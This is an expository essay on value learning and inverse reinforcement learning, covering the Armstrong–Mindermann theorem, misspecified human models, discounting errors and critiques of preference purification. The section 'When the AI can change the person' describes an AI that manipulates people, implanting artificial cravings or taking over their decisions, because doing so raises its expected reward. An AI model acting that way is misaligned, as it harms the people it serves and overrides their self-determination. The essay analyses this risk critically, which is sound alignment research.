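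The AI also has to know what the parts of the code mean. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong warns that a variable's name doesn't prove what it represents. A function that rises when Bob looks confident might be Alice's estimate of how strong his hand is or, if she thinks he is a bluffer, of how weak it is. Armstrong would be more willing to call it an estimate of Bob's hand if it adjusted in the right direction whenever Bob showed his cards.

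Alice's friends could tell whether she wants Bob or money without reading any code, by seeing how she responds when Bob flirts with her or what she does after glimpsing his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up about a "non-human Alice", Armstrong replies that there could be an agent who wants Bob but acts in every situation just like someone who wants money. Alice's friends don't consider this possibility because nobody they know is like that.

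The theorem applies to human observers as well as to AI. Yet people often agree about what someone wants and when they are being irrational. Most would say, for example, that being drunk impairs judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong therefore describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Designers could find the assumptions people already use and give them to the AI. The AI could then use the same assumptions for everyone, whereas it could infer little about other people's values from learning one person's.

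A commenter objected that the assumptions in people's heads are as hard to identify as their preferences. Armstrong agreed that identifying the assumptions was no easier, but did not think the problem was insoluble. The commenter also worried that an AI that copied people's present assumptions would wrongly infer what someone wants in cases where people would change their own judgement after more reflection. This could happen even when people agree with each other, since they can all make the same mistake.

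### Evidence from inside the brain

The Alice example suggests a way round the theorem, which assumes that the AI sees only what a person does. Two brains can produce the same behaviour by different processes, and a brain scan could reveal the difference.

An observer can have three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent would do in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the agent's internal parts and how they are connected. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what the parts mean, such as which represent beliefs and which represent preferences.

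The theorem shows that black-box knowledge is not enough to determine an agent's values. White-box knowledge contains more information but still doesn't determine which parts of the agent are beliefs and which are preferences. Suppose a brain had two modules that both fed into a third. An observer could label them beliefs, preferences and an action selector, but swapping the first two labels would leave the connections between the modules unchanged. The observer could also draw the boundaries so that the action selector included almost the whole brain and the other modules only passed signals along, as with the indifferent planner. Requiring preferences to change more slowly than beliefs would rule out some of these labellings, but that requirement is also a normative assumption.

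So the theorem does not strictly apply to brain data, and using such data might greatly reduce the number of assumptions needed. Armstrong proposes looking for the comparisons people make within their own mental models. The commenter pointed out that someone thinking about a friend has a model of the friend's preferences in their brain, and the AI must not attribute those preferences to the wrong person. The AI would also need a rule about whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks that reflexes do not, but that people's attitudes to their own reflexes do.

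The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to say that their models and data were not good enough for this and would not be in ten years. Armstrong admitted that he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience and that his idea was mostly science fiction for the moment. The commenter still called this the approach to value learning they were most optimistic about.

### Assumptions about how people plan

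Another reply is that real planners have structure, so the AI need not take a planner like −p seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann consider theories that treat human biases as the best use of limited thinking time, which would greatly restrict p. But they think such a theory would be extremely difficult to apply, and it wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A weaker assumption is that people are close to rational, and a later experiment on simulated people tests how much this helps.

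A reader, Veedrac, objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is about mathematical functions, not physical people. It does not show that a person who competently pursues a good outcome is physically as simple as one who pursues a bad outcome and fails at it perfectly. Armstrong answers in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that having preferences is an interpretation observers choose for a purpose, not a fact about a person. People find one interpretation natural because they evolved the ability to understand others by imagining themselves in their place. In his view, an AI without this ability could predict people perfectly and would not be wrong to conclude that they are fully rational.

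Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder things, but which of two things is hotter is not a matter of interpretation. Veedrac thought that someone who prefers a happy life to one of agony likewise really does prefer it, whatever function an observer writes down.

Veedrac's view of preferences is compatible with the theorem. If happiness and agony are different physical states of the brain, an AI with a sufficiently good theory of the mind could identify which is which. But that theory would have to use information beyond behaviour. Veedrac's argument is mainly a reason to hope that this information exists and that somebody can find it.

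### How many assumptions would be enough?

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) complains that readers treat the theorem either as irrelevant or as proof that nobody can know anything.

In the optimistic case, designers label a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring as a bias, and add the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. The AI uses the labels and the assumption to learn roughly what a preference is. It can then make sense of psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, which contain far more information about human biases than the designers could supply.

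Without the labels, the AI can treat all this writing as just more behaviour. It could predict that a psychologist would write a paper calling anchoring a bias without taking the paper as evidence that anchoring is one. Similarly, a language model may be very good at predicting how people use the word "mistake", but an AI that acts on what people call mistakes also needs a rule for when to believe them.

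In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and more similar to a taste than to racial bias or hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. The AI might then learn categories that fit all the labelled examples but are wrong for other cases. Designers could correct the errors they notice, but new ones would appear in the next unfamiliar area. More intelligence would not help, just as it would not help an image classifier whose training labels left the categories ambiguous.

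Sammy Martin, a commenter, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone may act on a racial bias but disapprove of the same act when they see it described. If preferences stay the same between acting and judging while many biases do not, the AI could look for mistakes where actions and judgements differ. Martin accepted that some labelling would still be necessary, but hoped this would reduce it. The morning requests in the dessert example allow a similar comparison, though the AI still needs an assumption about whether the request or the choice is the mistake.

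### When the AI can change the person

An AI that learned to separate people's preferences from their mistakes could use this knowledge against them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they like what they bought. The purchases fit this conclusion, but they also fit the explanation that the advertisements overrode people's judgement without changing their tastes.

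Even an AI that thinks the second explanation is almost certainly right may have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose that leaving someone alone is worth 5 to them. Giving them an artificial craving that is very easy to satisfy would reduce this to 4.98, judged by what they really want. If the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the craving counts as a real preference, in which case satisfying it is worth 10, the expected value of creating it is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4.98, or about 5.03. This is more than 5, so the AI creates the craving.

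Even an AI that is certain of the right reward function can gain by taking over an irrational person's decisions and making that person a perfect maximiser of the function. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not account for mental integrity or self-determination. *The dangers in algorithms* (2022) concludes that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. It recommends that an AI learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. But the theorem implies that an AI that learns from behaviour at all must assume something about people's mistakes, whether or not anyone writes that assumption down as a separate model.

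### A different limit: predicting behaviour in new places

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI can predict the person perfectly and ask whether it can find out what the person wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study almost the reverse problem, in which an observer tries to predict an AI system. The observer knows how much utility each outcome gave the system and assumes that the system always chooses what it believes is best. But the observer doesn't know the system's model of the world and has seen the system act in only one environment.

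In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to maximise a health score. In the original environment, A scores 0.4 on average and B scores 0.6, so the AI chooses B. Its beliefs about each treatment's effects there are correct. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a good level.

Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both fit everything the observer has seen. In one, treatment A would score 0.2 for the new patients and treatment B would score 0.8. In the other, A would score 0.8 and B would score 0.4. The AI may have learned either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

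Without any observations, the AI's belief about B's advantage over A for the new patients could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The observations narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, whichever model the AI has learned. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the range is narrow enough to rule out a decision. A decision is more likely to be ruled out when the new condition was already common in the original environment. They also prove that behaviour alone does not reveal whether an AI believes its own decisions are fair or harmful.

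More observation can remove this limit, but not the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. Watching the medical AI treat the new patients would show which treatment it chose. Shah's idealised value learner can observe a person this way, because it can put them in any simulated environment. It would know that the person takes cake in all of them, but would still need an assumption to decide whether they should have had fruit.

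## What follows when the built-in model of people is wrong

Designers who supply the missing assumption about how preferences produce behaviour will not get it exactly right. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a complete account would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. A model that differs from how people really behave is misspecified, as every model simple enough to write down will be. If a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate values, designers can start with a rough one and repair it as they notice its failures. But if a slight error can produce badly wrong values, gradual repair may not help until the model is almost perfect.

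### Why more data does not help

More data usually corrects a bad estimate, but not when the built-in model of people is wrong. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why by fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose y is x². Data with x between 0 and 1 gives a line with a slope of 1, while data with x between 2 and 3 gives a slope of 5. A million more points between 0 and 1 would bring the estimated slope closer to 1, but the line would still predict about 10 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. No slope is correct, and the best-fitting one depends on which values of x the data covers.

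A capable AI would replace a wrong model of people if the error showed up in its predictions, but an error in the inferred utility function may not show up, because the data never include the true one. This limits one commenter's objection that such an AI would notice the poor fit and switch to a better model. Steinhardt gives the example of a shop that records what people drink but not the weather. Its customers prefer cold drinks on warm days. A model of their choices might attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature, or conclude that customers barely care which drink they get. Either model may predict sales well enough while being wrong about what people want.

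### A long-term plan mistaken for a taste

Steinhardt and Evans applied this argument to IRL in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In one of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal can do better, but only if it gets nearly all the details right.

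Suppose the first model gives a probability of 0.99 to boring work every day. It gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. The second model predicts day 100 with certainty, but its designers built in a 6 per cent chance of a day off on each earlier day. This person never takes one, so the second model gives the record a probability of 0.94⁹⁹, or about 0.0022. The evidence therefore favours the first model, which is wrong, by 1.7 to 1. If the person completes ten such projects, the ratio rises to about 190 to 1, and an AI that began by considering the two models equally likely is more than 99 per cent sure that the person likes boring work. It would expect them to keep doing it even if a short cut to the goal appeared.

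The real world may offer richer clues, since people read differently when studying for an exam than when reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans think relying on such clues is reasonable but not certain to work. They point out that linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the programs that best predicted the next word had long treated language as a plain sequence.

An AI can also mistake a person's ignorance or constraints for preferences. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an AI that assumes they knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk. If the AI wrongly thinks a person could have done something, it may infer that they place a high value on not doing it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

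Steinhardt and Evans also ran the calculation for a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. One program modelled her as rational apart from random slips. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the program attributed her whole record to random slips, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay greatly reduces the value of something available now but barely changes the value of something already far off. This program never gave a high probability that the task was worth less to Alice than the effort.

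Someone can care about a task and still put it off. Suppose doing the work has a utility of −1 for Alice, finishing it brings her 2.5 a day later, and she divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33. She therefore waits, and the next day she makes the same comparison again. On the last day she can't put it off, so she does the work, because 0.25 is better than nothing. Someone who discounts by the same factor each day would never wait like this, because a task worth doing would always be worth more to them today than tomorrow. An observer who assumes that kind of discounting has to conclude, each day Alice waits, that the task isn't worth doing to her.

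Some of these difficulties disappear under Shah's idealisation, because an AI with the complete human policy would see the goal on day 100 and could test what Alice does with different deadlines. Steinhardt similarly suggested judging a model by its predictions across many situations that could have occurred. But he and Evans give a case where even this is not enough. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that worked for everyone were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, but it may still be false.

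### What a correct model leaves open

Even with a correct model of people, an AI will find that several reward functions fit the same behaviour. When b is unknown, as in the dessert example, the AI can't detect any difference if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number.

A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping. Assign a number Φ to each state, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the discounted number for the new state, minus the number for the old one:

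R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor. The additions work like a loan at a fair rate of interest. Let γ be 0.95, and let Φ be 1,053 when the person is in debt and 0 otherwise. Borrowing then adds 0.95 × 1,053, or about 1,000. Repaying one step later subtracts 1,053, which discounts to about 1,000 at the time of borrowing, so the two cancel. If the debt lasts longer, each extra step subtracts about 53 in interest, and the discounted total is still zero. From the person's choices, the AI can't tell whether they love borrowing and hate repaying in exactly these proportions or feel nothing about either.

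The third ambiguity arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket wins one time in ten. A reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing has the same expected value as a reward of 1 win or lose, so both lead to the same purchases.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when these three kinds of change can turn one into the other. Using the wrong one is therefore harmless as long as the AI acts in the same environment and discounts the future in the same way. Otherwise, the ambiguity matters. An AI that plans with a discount factor of 0.99 would value the loan at about −42 and go to some trouble to avoid it, though the person may not care. An AI that found a lottery with even odds would value a ticket at 5 under one reward function and 1 under the other. Skalse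 and Abate show that none of the standard models of people can guarantee a reward function that still leads to the right policy when the environment or discounting changes. An ambitious value learner would have to act in new conditions over long periods, so it can't assume this ambiguity is harmless.

### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate then ask what happens if the person does not behave as the model assumes. They judge the inferred reward function by two standards. The first is that it has the same best policies as the true one, which is enough for an AI that can find and follow a best policy. The second is that it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, which is also enough for an AI that can only manage a less good policy.

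Three possible models of a person are perfect optimality, the Boltzmann model, and maximum causal entropy, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. A person who fits the last model may often choose an action that isn't the best.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimal** | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even if the model is correct |
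| **Boltzmann** | Any pattern of slips, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of b, the constant for reliability |
| **Maximum causal entropy** | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

The Boltzmann model does fairly well by the first standard, identifying the best option. The AI can still do this if the exact formula is wrong and the person chooses carefully in the morning but carelessly at night. But the carelessness would distort the full ranking, because the AI would infer that choices made at night matter less to the person.

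But this tolerance requires that people choose the best option more often than any other. The person who wants to give up sugar but eats cake on seven evenings out of ten doesn't meet this condition, and neither does Alice. The Boltzmann model is therefore robust to erratic choices but not to habitual mistakes, which are the ones an AI would most need to identify to do better than people do.

#### A wrong discount rate

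All three models also need the right discount factor. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that with a wrong one, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies, but they assumed that a nearly correct one would give nearly correct results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same pair, shows that even a small error in the discount factor can lead to large errors in the results.

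The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Two functions at a distance of 0.5 are considered almost unrelated. One theorem covers any model of people that is unaffected by potential shaping, as models with ordinary exponential discounting generally are. It shows that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be at a distance below 0.5 from the true one, except in an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next.

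For example, suppose a bank gives fruit to customers who take the loan and cake to those who refuse it. A customer with a discount factor of 0.95 values the loan at zero and prefers cake to fruit by 5, in the same units as the money. If b is 0.17, they refuse the loan 70 per cent of the time. The AI has the correct b and loan terms but assumes a discount factor of 0.96, which makes the loan worth about −10.5. At that value, someone with no preference between the desserts would refuse more often than this customer does, so the AI infers that the customer prefers fruit by 5.5.

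An error of 0.01 in the discount factor reversed the inferred preference. With a larger loan, a smaller error would reverse it too. Researchers can't measure the true discount factor precisely, since published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

The same theorem holds for mistakes about the environment, including mistakes about what the person believes about it. Suppose someone pays 1 for a lottery ticket because they think it wins one time in ten. The purchase makes sense if they value the prize at 10 or more. If the AI wrongly assumes they know the true odds are one in a thousand, it has to infer that they value the prize at 1,000 or more.

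These theorems concern the worst case. A designer who knew that people's reward functions contain no large sums that cancel out in this way could exclude reward functions that do, and the guarantee might return. For example, if only one event in the environment carries reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. Skalse and Abate mention this option but warn that it works only if the true reward function has not been excluded.

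Hyperbolic discounting makes the problem harder because no single discount factor is then correct. Skalse and Abate note that most work on IRL assumes exponential discounting, although a large body of behavioural research finds that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In 2024 they suggested further work on whether their theorem about wrong discount factors has a counterpart for hyperbolic discounters.

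#### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of people, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1 when the person's policy differs even slightly from what the model predicts. For example, two people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. If one prefers cake by 0.001 and the other prefers fruit by 0.001, then with b = 1 the first chooses cake on 50.025 per cent of evenings and the second on 49.975 per cent.

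This case is less alarming than the theorem, because neither person would mind much if the AI got it wrong. The distance measure ignores how strongly people feel, so an error about a trivial preference counts as much as one about a vital one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a different measure, or an analysis of likely errors instead of possible ones, might give weaker but more favourable guarantees. The result on discounting is more worrying, because the sums can be large and the person can have a definite preference.

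### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though their first result is negative. They represent the reward function with a list of parameters θ, such as the values of different desserts, and the AI chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in the AI's model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

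Suppose actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Hong and colleagues prove that for any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every θ, but whose values the AI gets badly wrong. The squared error in θ is more than half the largest that the range of parameters allows. They construct this person by changing the model's probabilities for the recorded actions and almost nothing else. If the driver turned the wheel by 12.37 degrees, the change affects that angle and almost nothing on either side, so the person's behaviour stays close to the model, but a completely different θ fits the record best. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since real people's habits would not differ from the model at exactly the actions that were recorded.

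Their positive result excludes such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of the probability of an action and plot it against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c, for both the model and the real person. Roughly, this means that if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose it over vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't send them back to vanilla. Under this condition, and if exactly one θ fits the data best,

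expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the average is over the situations that the person actually meets.

In the dessert example, let θ be the advantage of cake over fruit, between −2 and 2, and let b be 1. Then c is about 0.105. Suppose the true θ is 0.62, so the Boltzmann model predicts cake on 65 per cent of evenings, but the person has cake on 70 per cent. The divergence is 0.0056, so the error in θ can't exceed about 0.33. The AI infers 0.85, an error of 0.23, and correctly concludes that the person prefers cake.

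Now suppose the person wants fruit, with θ at −0.85, but gives in and eats cake on 70 per cent of evenings. The model predicts cake on only 30 per cent. The divergence is 0.34 and the bound rises to about 2.5, more than half the range of θ. The AI again infers a θ of 0.85, which has the wrong sign, but the error of 1.7 is well within the bound.

Hong and colleagues also work out how the divergence depends on particular biases. If the person discounts by γ* and the AI assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

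2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of possible actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions and rewards up to 1, confusing 0.50 with 0.51 allows a divergence of about 0.4. Confusing 0.95 with 0.96 allows one of 50, which excludes almost nothing. So the bound does shrink in proportion to the error, but for people who care about the distant future it is too loose to be much comfort.

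Skalse and Abate raise other objections. Many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and two of them with very similar parameters can lead to opposite policies. An error of 0.33 doesn't matter if the person prefers cake by 0.62, but it could reverse the choice if they prefer it by 0.1. They also think the log-concavity condition is obscure and that nobody has shown when to expect it to hold. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it, and warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could get a catastrophically bad answer without knowing.

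#### A test with ten players

Hong and colleagues also tested their prediction with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The AI had to infer the pad's position from their flying. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an AI that assumed near-perfect flying put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined flights, then mixed it with a near-perfect pilot in varying proportions to produce increasingly accurate models of the players. As the models became more accurate, the error in the pad's inferred position shrank, with no sudden failures. The researchers saw the same pattern with simulated biases. *Human irrationality* had also found, with simulated people, that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did more harm than the irrationality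 itself.

This is encouraging evidence that ordinary human clumsiness is not adversarial. But the researchers knew where the pad was, so they could see how people fly towards it and build that into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine a person's real θ, so designers can use the bound to reason about how errors spread, but not to check whether their model of that person is close enough.

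### People who are still learning

Another approach is to assume less about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the competent demonstrator with one who starts out badly and improves, like a viewer who tries several kinds of film before discovering they like thrillers. The AI sees the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoyed them.

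In the first version, the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average regret per choice, compared with taking the best option from the start, shrinks towards zero. If the person's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), an AI can keep its total loss to at most 1 + f(T) when there is only one situation. With more situations, the 1 is replaced by the number of situations. For example, if there is one situation and f(T) is the square root of T, the AI loses at most 11 after 100 choices and at most 101 after 10,000, or about 0.01 per choice.

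The method copies whatever the person did last time in the same situation. This is imitation, so it has the limit that Christiano described. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better with a learner of this kind, because the AI can learn which option is best but can't reliably learn how much better it is. For example, someone who settles on thrillers might like them slightly more than comedies or much more.

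In their second version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. The AI can now learn from the person's continuing mistakes, since people make more of them when options are close in value. It chooses the rewards that would produce the frequencies it has seen so far, and the researchers prove a bound on its largest error. To fix the scale, they assume that the rewards add up to a known total. They conjecture, but have not proved, that an AI could also closely match the person's policy.

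Both versions allow for early mistakes but not permanent ones. A person who prefers fruit but gives in to cake for the rest of their life never becomes a no-regret learner, so an AI that assumes they are one will infer that they wanted cake.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the formula for how people choose. Instead, someone sets a number ε for each demonstrator, the most that this person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The AI keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall is no more than their ε.

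Suppose the rewards for cake and fruit add up to 1. The first demonstrator eats cake on 70 per cent of evenings, with a declared ε of 0.2. If fruit is better by some amount, this person loses an average of 0.7 of that amount per evening. That loss can be at most 0.2, so fruit can be better by at most 0.29. By the same reasoning, cake can be better by at most 0.67. A second demonstrator eats fruit on 90 per cent of evenings, with an ε of 0.05, so cake can be better by at most 0.06. Together, the two demonstrators leave a range from a 0.06 advantage for cake to a 0.29 advantage for fruit, although neither behaved perfectly.

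Kim and colleagues assume that no declared ε is too small, so the tests never exclude a correct reward function. Under this assumption, adding demonstrators can shrink the set of remaining reward functions but never enlarge it. They also derive a bound on how badly the best policy could do under any reward function in the set. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and has a small ε. It can also be small when no demonstrator comes close, if they fail in varied enough ways and the declared ε values are tight. For two standard methods that combine all the data into a single estimate, Kim and colleagues construct cases where a large error remains even though their own bound is arbitrarily small. They report that experiments in gridworlds and in fine-tuning language models agree with the theory.

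The set always includes the reward function that values everything equally, since nobody falls short under it, so the AI needs another rule for choosing among the functions in the set. Choosing ε is a larger difficulty. If fruit is really better by 0.5, the first demonstrator loses 0.35 per evening, and the declared ε of 0.2 excludes the true reward function. To declare a safe ε, somebody has to know roughly how far the person's behaviour falls short of what they want. That may be feasible for robot operators whose employer has already tested their skill, but for a person's whole life it requires the same judgement about mistakes that the mistake model was supposed to supply. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators are imperfectly pursuing the same reward function, so if one likes cake more than the other, it has to count that difference in taste as a difference in skill.

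## Whether people have a utility function to infer

The work on misspecification measures how far an inferred reward function is from the true one, which makes sense only if a true one exists. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is compatible with a true reward function that behaviour cannot reveal. A more basic objection is that a person may have no utility function at all. In that case, even a perfect list of the person's mistakes would not help an AI infer one.

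Critics give different reasons for doubting that people have a utility function. People's preferences may contradict each other, they may depend on the order in which a person encounters experiences and arguments, or people may value things that can't be ranked on a single scale. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah called inconsistent values and values that vary with experience different ways of describing the same problem. But a reply to one of these objections may not answer the others.

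### Preferences that contradict each other

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees a utility function only for people whose preferences obey four axioms. Completeness requires that they can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Continuity requires their preferences to vary continuously with the probabilities of outcomes. Independence requires that if they prefer A to B, they still prefer A when both options have an equal chance of being replaced by the same third outcome.

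Many people break the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, present in this form:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1** | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| **Situation 2** | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

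People commonly take the safer gamble in Situation 1 and the riskier one in Situation 2. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $2.5 million be 1, and that of $500,000 be u. The choice in Situation 1 implies that u > 0.1 + 0.89u, so u must be more than about 0.909. The choice in Situation 2 implies that 0.1 > 0.11u, so u must also be less than about 0.909, which means that no utility function fits both choices.

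An AI with a mistake model could treat one of the two choices as an error. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had made both choices himself, did this. He imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets and ignored the 89 that, in each situation, pay the same whichever gamble one takes. With the other 11 tickets, the choice in both situations is between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the certain sum, so he switched to the safer gamble in Situation 2 and felt that he had corrected an error.

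This is about as strong as evidence gets that a consistent preference lay behind the inconsistent choices, because Savage found it himself, but Infante and colleagues are not persuaded. They point out that Savage consulted his feelings about a third choice and decided to trust them more than his feelings about the other two. That was reasonable, but it does not show that someone who resolved the conflict the other way would be wrong.

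Often there is even less evidence. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

### The inner rational agent

Economists who want to correct such choices often try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling this preference purification. They argue that economists who do this treat each person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they affect behaviour. Armstrong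 and Mindermann's model has the same form, with the reward function R as the agent's preferences and the planner p as the shell, so the criticism also applies to ambitious value learning.

Infante and colleagues object that this inner agent has no known basis in psychology. Identifying it with System 2, psychologists' term for slow, reflective thinking, doesn't clearly solve the problem. System 2 evolved as a later addition to the fast, automatic System 1, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

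Their main argument is a thought experiment about cake and fruit. In a cafeteria, Joe picks whichever is displayed more prominently on the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi, a computer's memory and all published information. He knows everything the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent dessert, and if these facts don't determine which is better for him, acting on that pull would break no rule of sound reasoning. His choices may therefore depend on the position of the cake, even though he makes no mistakes.

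If a truly rational person must have a preference between cake and fruit, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily. An AI would learn nothing about what Joe prefers from this, because Joe never had the invented preference.

The argument assumes that the facts leave the choice open. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that rules this out, but they accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. For example, when energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, people often fail to pick the cheapest, though nobody doubts that they would rather pay less. An AI could correct many errors of this kind without settling whether Joe has an inner rational agent.

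*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by basing it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This avoids the inner agent, because it treats coherence as a standard for judging Joe's preferences, not as a description of a hidden part of his mind. But coherence alone can show only that Joe's two choices conflict, and an AI that serves his dessert also needs to know which one he should give up.

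Hausman defended purification but denied that sound reasoning always yields a complete ranking. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

### Values that depend on the order of events

Someone could have perfectly consistent preferences today and still have no settled utility function, because those preferences might have developed differently. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* thought it trivially true that he would be less single-minded about altruism if he had discovered effective altruism a couple of years later, after taking on another identity.

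Starting from the person as they are now removes variation caused by their past, but their views could still develop in different ways. Suppose a woman inherits a fortune and an AI simulates 100 ways she might think about what to do with it. In 60 of them, she first hears an argument about the needs of distant strangers and gives most of the money to charity. In the other 40, she first hears an argument about what people owe their families and gives it to her relatives. She is sincere and thoughtful every time. Running more simulations would estimate the 60 per cent more precisely, but it wouldn't show which outcome she really wants.

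Some changes of this kind are easy to handle. If she later finds out that the charity wasted its donations, her new preference is better informed than the old one, and an AI can aim for the better-informed preference. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and say that it might extend to what people would want after more reflection. Cases are harder when values drift, or when a person deliberately takes up a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the later preferences are then no more rational or better informed than the earlier ones. Averaging over a person's past, present and future selves doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves open how much weight each self should get.

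*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the objection further by arguing that interaction partly constructs preferences rather than just revealing them. An AI that talks to the woman about her inheritance will help shape what she wants. If it judges its success only by whether it satisfies the preferences she expresses, it can't distinguish respecting her judgement from persuading her to accept whatever it was going to do anyway.

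The best reply is that the order of arguments may rarely change a person's most important values if nobody is pressuring them. Dai's two-stage proposal tries to keep such pressure out. If 98 of the 100 simulated women made the same choice about the money, most people would be content to let the AI act on that choice. Nobody knows how often the simulations would agree this closely, since no one can rerun a real life with the arguments in a different order.

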